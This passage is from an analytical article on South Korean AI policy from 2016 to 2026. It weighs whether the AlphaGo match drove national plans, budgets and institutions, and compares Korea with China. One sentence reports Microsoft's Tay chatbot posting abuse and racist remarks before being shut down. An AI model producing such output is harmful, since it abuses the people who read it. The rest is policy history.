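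The wider policy survived Park's impeachment. On 27 December, less than three weeks after the impeachment vote, ministries jointly published the plan for an "intelligent information society" that the government had promised in March. According to Korea Exposé, Moon Jae-in's government inherited the drive towards the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Moon's rival Ahn Cheol-soo, a former software entrepreneur, had attacked Moon's proposed committee as top-down control, so the candidates were arguing about who should lead the effort rather than whether to make one. This continuity doesn't show that each project kept its budget. The national strategic projects were probably more vulnerable to Park's fall than long-running work such as Exobrain, because they had begun as a presidential initiative.

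### Company laboratories and student demand

Defenders can also point to changes outside state research spending. Several of the institute's founders expanded their own AI research. Kim Jin-hyung reported in 2019 that Samsung Electronics had set up AI centres in six countries, Naver had a laboratory in Europe and LG had one in Canada. He also gave a figure of 1,000 AI staff for Samsung, but this may have been a hiring target.

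These laboratories show that the companies took AI seriously, but they owed little to the plan. The companies were building separately, and abroad, where the researchers were. Kim Jin-hyung cited a count by the Canadian company Element AI of only 168 leading AI specialists in Korea, out of about 22,000 worldwide. A Chinese institute, using a broader definition, counted 2,664. Korean companies with global competitors would have had to look overseas even if Lee Sedol had won.

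Universities responded too. In May 2017 KAIST opened an AI institute with 66 faculty members from 18 departments and schools. Since they came from within the university, the institute was less of an expansion than it might appear. KAIST had also run a state-supported AI research centre from 1990 to 2002.

The change among students is more striking. According to Kim Jin-hyung's figures, the number of KAIST undergraduates choosing computer science fell as low as 42 a year, then recovered to 90, jumped to 138, and rose to 144 and 160. In 2019 it was 157, counting only the spring term. If the figures are for consecutive years, the jump from 90 to 138 came in 2016, the year of the match. AlphaGo may well have attracted some of these students, but the recovery had begun several years earlier, and American universities saw a similar rush without a comparable match. At Stanford, 44 percent of engineering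 students were majoring in computer science in 2018, compared with 21.5 percent at KAIST in 2019.

An increase in applicants could not produce more engineers unless universities added places. Seoul National University had cut its yearly computer science intake from 90 students to 55 and, according to Kim Jin-hyung's figures, had not raised it again.

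## AlphaGo's place in Korean AI strategy from 2016 to 2026

Every elected president of South Korea since 2016 has announced a national plan for AI. Those who see the AlphaGo shock as a lasting turning point consider these plans its main legacy. They argue that the match put AI on the national agenda and that later governments had to keep it there. Sceptics argue that the policies had other causes, such as slow growth, Chinese competition and, from late 2022, ChatGPT, and that people credited the match only afterwards.

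These views can be tested against the plans, which officials used to justify public spending. A plan that mentions AlphaGo is good evidence that officials still thought it mattered, but leaving it out is much weaker evidence that they no longer did. Moon Jae-in, for example, had little reason to credit AlphaGo as a wake-up call, because his predecessor, Park Geun-hye, had adopted that message as her own.

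### From AlphaGo to the Fourth Industrial Revolution

The best support for the view that AlphaGo was a turning point is the plan for an "intelligent information society" that ministries published on 27 December 2016. Korean policy scholars Sung Wook-joon and Hwang Sungsoo (2017) discussed the plan six months later in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*. They called AlphaGo's appearance the decisive reason for Korean interest in the subject and wrote that the AlphaGo shock and the Fourth Industrial Revolution had together sped up policymaking.

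It is more accurate to say that AlphaGo sped up South Korea's AI strategy than that it caused it. From October to December 2015, the Science ministry ran an advisory group of officials and outside experts on intelligent information. In January 2016, about two months before Lee Sedol's first game against AlphaGo, the government announced that it would draw up a national strategy. News reports from March only hinted at this preparation.

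Work sped up after the match. A joint council of officials and private experts began meeting in May, and a government-wide task force started in September. The December plan set out twelve tasks for the period to 2030. Five concerned society: schools, employment, the safety net, law and ethics, and dangers such as cyberattacks. The government had put these questions off in March but kept its promise to return to them. Sung and Hwang cited no budget figure for the plan. They welcomed its breadth but complained that people still disagreed about what an intelligent information society was.

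The plan's full title described it as a response to the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a slogan that had become the official reason for AI policy within nine months of the match. Sung and Hwang distrusted the slogan, noting that writers had announced a fourth industrial revolution several times before, as with atomic energy in 1948 and computers in the 1970s, and that Park's equally vague "creative economy" had confused earlier policy. The slogan could not help the government decide what to buy, but it gave ministries with no interest in Go or computing a reason to join in, and it outlasted Park's presidency.

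The Moon government's November 2017 plan for the fourth industrial revolution does not mention AlphaGo. *革新的成長に向けた人中心の「第4次産業革命対応計画」* (2017), translated from Korean by Japan's trade agency JETRO, begins with slow growth. It cites Bank of Korea estimates that put the economy's potential growth at 3.7 percent a year for 2006–2010 but only 2.8 percent for 2016–2020. It also cites youth unemployment, a quality of life that had risen much less than GDP, and the strategies of the United States, Germany, Japan and China. Its example of AI from March 2016 is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down after 16 hours because it was posting abuse and racist remarks.

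Officials also criticized the overlap among recent programs, saying it had made steady long-term support difficult. Park's government had announced 19 "future growth engines" in 2014, nine national strategic projects in August 2016, including the 768 billion won AI project, and twelve new industries that December. Moon's government proposed merging the growth engines and strategic projects into 13 fields, including AI. Officials grouped AI with new drugs and renewable energy as a widely useful but immature technology that needed long-term research. Although they expected to use AI in nearly every sector, from hospitals to fish farms, its place as one of 13 fields only twenty months after the match suggests that the match had not made it the country's first priority.

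Government funding is better evidence of a lasting effect. The South Korean government expected to invest about 2.2 trillion won in "intelligent technologies" by 2022, including roughly 400 billion in 2018, twice the yearly average that Park had promised. However, the total also covered quantum technology, new materials and brain science. The investment again included Exobrain, the language project from 2013.

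In May 2018 the Science ministry announced an AI research strategy, also worth 2.2 trillion won and running to 2022. This may well have been the same money. According to OpenGov Asia (2018), the ministry wanted to make South Korea an AI power by 2022 and acknowledged that the country was well behind China and the United States. The Chinese city of Tianjin alone had just announced funds about eight times as large. The ministry planned six AI graduate schools and the training of 1,400 researchers and 3,600 data specialists. Even if the strategy brought no extra money, it addressed Korea's shortage of researchers more directly than the company-led institute had.

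### Moon's speech and the 2019 strategy

On 28 October 2019 Moon spoke at DEVIEW, a large conference for Korean AI developers. He began with an elderly man who had collapsed at home and called for help to a smart speaker, which alerted the emergency services. He then mentioned AlphaGo in a single sentence, saying that its victory over Lee "might be seen as just the beginning of artificial intelligence". As a precedent from Korean history, he cited the aftermath of the 1997 Asian financial crisis, when the country had taken the lead in the internet. He did not include the defeat at Go in this account of national renewal.

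The speech opens the South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and that sentence is the document's only mention of AlphaGo. In the strategy itself, officials based their case on the trade conflict between the United States and China, Japan's export controls against Korea, weak demand for Korean ships and cars, and Korea's ageing population. The share of Koreans over 65 had doubled from 7 to 14 percent in 18 years, a change that took 24 years in Japan and 73 in the United States.

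The government's goals for 2030 included raising South Korea from tenth to third in the world for digital competitiveness and an economic gain of up to 455 trillion won. It had budgeted 1.71 trillion won for data, networks and AI together for 2020, up from 1.16 trillion in 2019.

The officials dated the government's AI policy from November 2017, when Moon's committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution began work. They left out the March 2016 plan, the trillion-won investment and the institute. Governments that want credit for a policy often date it from their own time in office, so this omission is poor evidence about AlphaGo's influence.

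The comparison of technology levels in the same document is more useful. On a scale where the United States is 100, a state institute put Korea at 73.9 and China at 71.8 in 2016. By 2018 Korea had risen to 81.6, but China had overtaken it at 88.1. Officials who wanted to convey urgency in 2019 therefore had a more recent and more worrying example than the lost Go match.

The South Korean government also made a more hopeful case for AI, based on chips. Korea held 58 percent of the world market for memory chips, and the government wanted to build on that position to make the country the leading maker of AI chips. It planned to spend 1.01 trillion won on them between 2020 and 2029, slightly more than Park had promised for all AI research over five years. Korea's chip exports would have given it a strong interest in AI even if AlphaGo had lost in 2016.

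### The pandemic, ChatGPT and the race with other states

Moon's next large programme, the Digital New Deal of July 2020, was a response to the COVID-19 recession. His government planned 58.2 trillion won of public and private investment by 2025 and hoped to create about 900,000 jobs. AI was by then a usual part of Korean stimulus packages, and some of the work involved preparing data for training AI. But the programme also paid for such things as wireless internet in schools, so the total includes more than AI spending.

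OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol launched a National AI Committee, which he chaired, and set the goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers by 2027. He expected companies to invest about 65 trillion won over four years. ChatGPT is a far more likely cause of these plans than AlphaGo, which could only play Go. Koreans could use ChatGPT at work, and it competed directly with firms such as Naver.

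The idea for such a committee predated the match, when Kim Byung-woon called for a presidential "control tower" for AI. In 2019, Moon's officials promised to rebuild the Fourth Industrial Revolution committee around AI. No president chaired a body devoted to AI alone until more than eight years after the match.

Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, reorganised it as the National AI Strategy Committee. In February 2026 the committee and the Science ministry (2026) published *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, the AI Action Plan for 2026–2028. The plan contains 99 tasks and keeps the goal of ranking among the top three. The committee justified it by citing Korea's need for growth and other governments' AI plans: the American AI Action Plan and the Chinese plan for global AI governance, both from July 2025, and the Genesis Mission, an American programme from November 2025 that links federal data,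 supercomputers and laboratories for AI research. AlphaGo does not appear in the summary, the chapter on computing and data, or the case for a national superintelligence institute.

The committee's case for that institute closely resembles the advice that ETRI's researchers gave in December 2015, before the match. The committee complained that, after ten years of plans, state institutes, companies and universities were still each running small projects of their own, and nobody was investing heavily or for the long term. In 2016 the government had wanted companies to lead such an institute, but the committee now wanted the state to take direct responsibility and to open the new institute by the end of 2026.

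As in 2016, the government moved quickly. The committee held about a hundred meetings in its first three months. It gave ministries 326 recommendations and set a deadline of the end of March 2026 for 81 of them, only weeks after publication. No Go match prompted this speed, so AlphaGo may explain less of the haste of March 2016 than critics assumed.

The committee did depart from earlier policy on one point. It judged that the United States and China were so far ahead in technology, capital and market size that Korea could no longer rely on catching up. It therefore chose to concentrate on "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the real world, where Korean manufacturing is an advantage. It wanted Korea to lead the world in this field by 2030.

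The plan also calls for a world-class Korean general-purpose AI model. The Science ministry had chosen five teams in August 2025 to compete to build one, and they were soon arguing about how much of the model had to be developed in Korea. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver's cloud company, partly because its model used a component from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models. Critics of the strict rule pointed out that developers everywhere build on openly available models. They have a good case on cost, and Alibaba can't take back a component that others have already downloaded. But a company that has never trained such a component may not be able to improve or replace it, and the programme was meant to give Korea that ability. Politicians had simply wanted technology like AlphaGo in 2016, but by 2026 the government had to decide how much of a Korean model could come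 from other developers' work.

### Fifty times the money

Park's pledge of one trillion won over five years averaged 200 billion won a year. Lee Jae-myung's government budgeted about 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, roughly fifty times that annual average.

| Year | Public money (won) | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020, yearly average promised | 200 billion | Intelligent information, mainly research |
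| 2018, planned | about 400 billion | Intelligent technologies, brain science, quantum technology, materials |
| 2020 | 1.71 trillion | Data, networks and AI |
| 2025 | 3.3 trillion | AI across government |
| 2026 | 10.1 trillion | AI across government |

The factor of fifty is only a rough guide because the spending categories changed so much. Lee Dong-wook estimated that only about a quarter of Park's pledge was new. The 2026 budget includes training, the use of AI in factories and public services, and computing. The government wanted at least 50,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, by the end of 2028. A figure for research alone would be much smaller. Inflation matters less because consumer prices rose by only about a quarter over the decade.

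Even with these reservations, the timing makes it hard to see AlphaGo as the main cause. The budget tripled in 2026, three years after ChatGPT and almost ten after the match. Those who see the match as a turning point can reply that the early plans built up the researchers, programmes and official expertise needed to spend such sums. This is plausible for the graduate schools but less convincing for processors, which a government can buy without ten years of preparation.

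### How well "Sputnik moment" fits

The Sputnik comparison may fit better than its users realise, because both countries had already started work before the shock. American engineers were developing a satellite when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and Korean officials were working on an AI strategy in early 2016. In both countries public alarm gave leaders a reason to move faster, spend more and set up new institutions.

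But Sputnik came from a hostile state, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead, while AlphaGo came from a London company with an American owner, and both countries were friendly to Korea. The fears Koreans voiced in 2016 were about jobs, patents and the weakness of their software industry. This difference affects what a government can usefully do. The United States could respond to Sputnik by having a state agency launch a satellite and later land people on the Moon. A Korean program that won at Go would have done little for Korea's economy, which needed researchers and companies with products to sell.

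As officials stopped mentioning AlphaGo, their language moved closer to that of the Sputnik era. Arguing for a superintelligence institute, the committee noted that American work towards human-level AI had acquired the name "AGI Manhattan Project", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. President Lee has also spoken of a "silent war". Such language suits a contest between states much better than the events of March 2016. It is still an awkward fit for Korea, because the United States, one of the two leaders Korea wants to catch, is its main ally.

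Some writers have called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment. The best known is Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, who made the comparison in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI also made it to The New York Times in July 2017. The rivalry in the analogy fits China better than South Korea, because AlphaGo came from an American-owned company and China's leaders regard the United States as a strategic competitor. AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Two months after the match, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

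The causal claim has the same weakness as in Korea. China had issued a three-year AI plan a year before Ke's defeat, and it is unlikely to have written a national strategy in only two months. Kai-Fu Lee also invested in Chinese AI companies, so he had a business interest in telling a story of national awakening. The professors are better witnesses because they had seen some of the planning. If the matches did alarm China, the alarm probably mattered most among officials and investors. The Chinese authorities stopped live broadcasts of Ke's games, whereas Korean television networks had shown Lee Sedol's live to the whole country.
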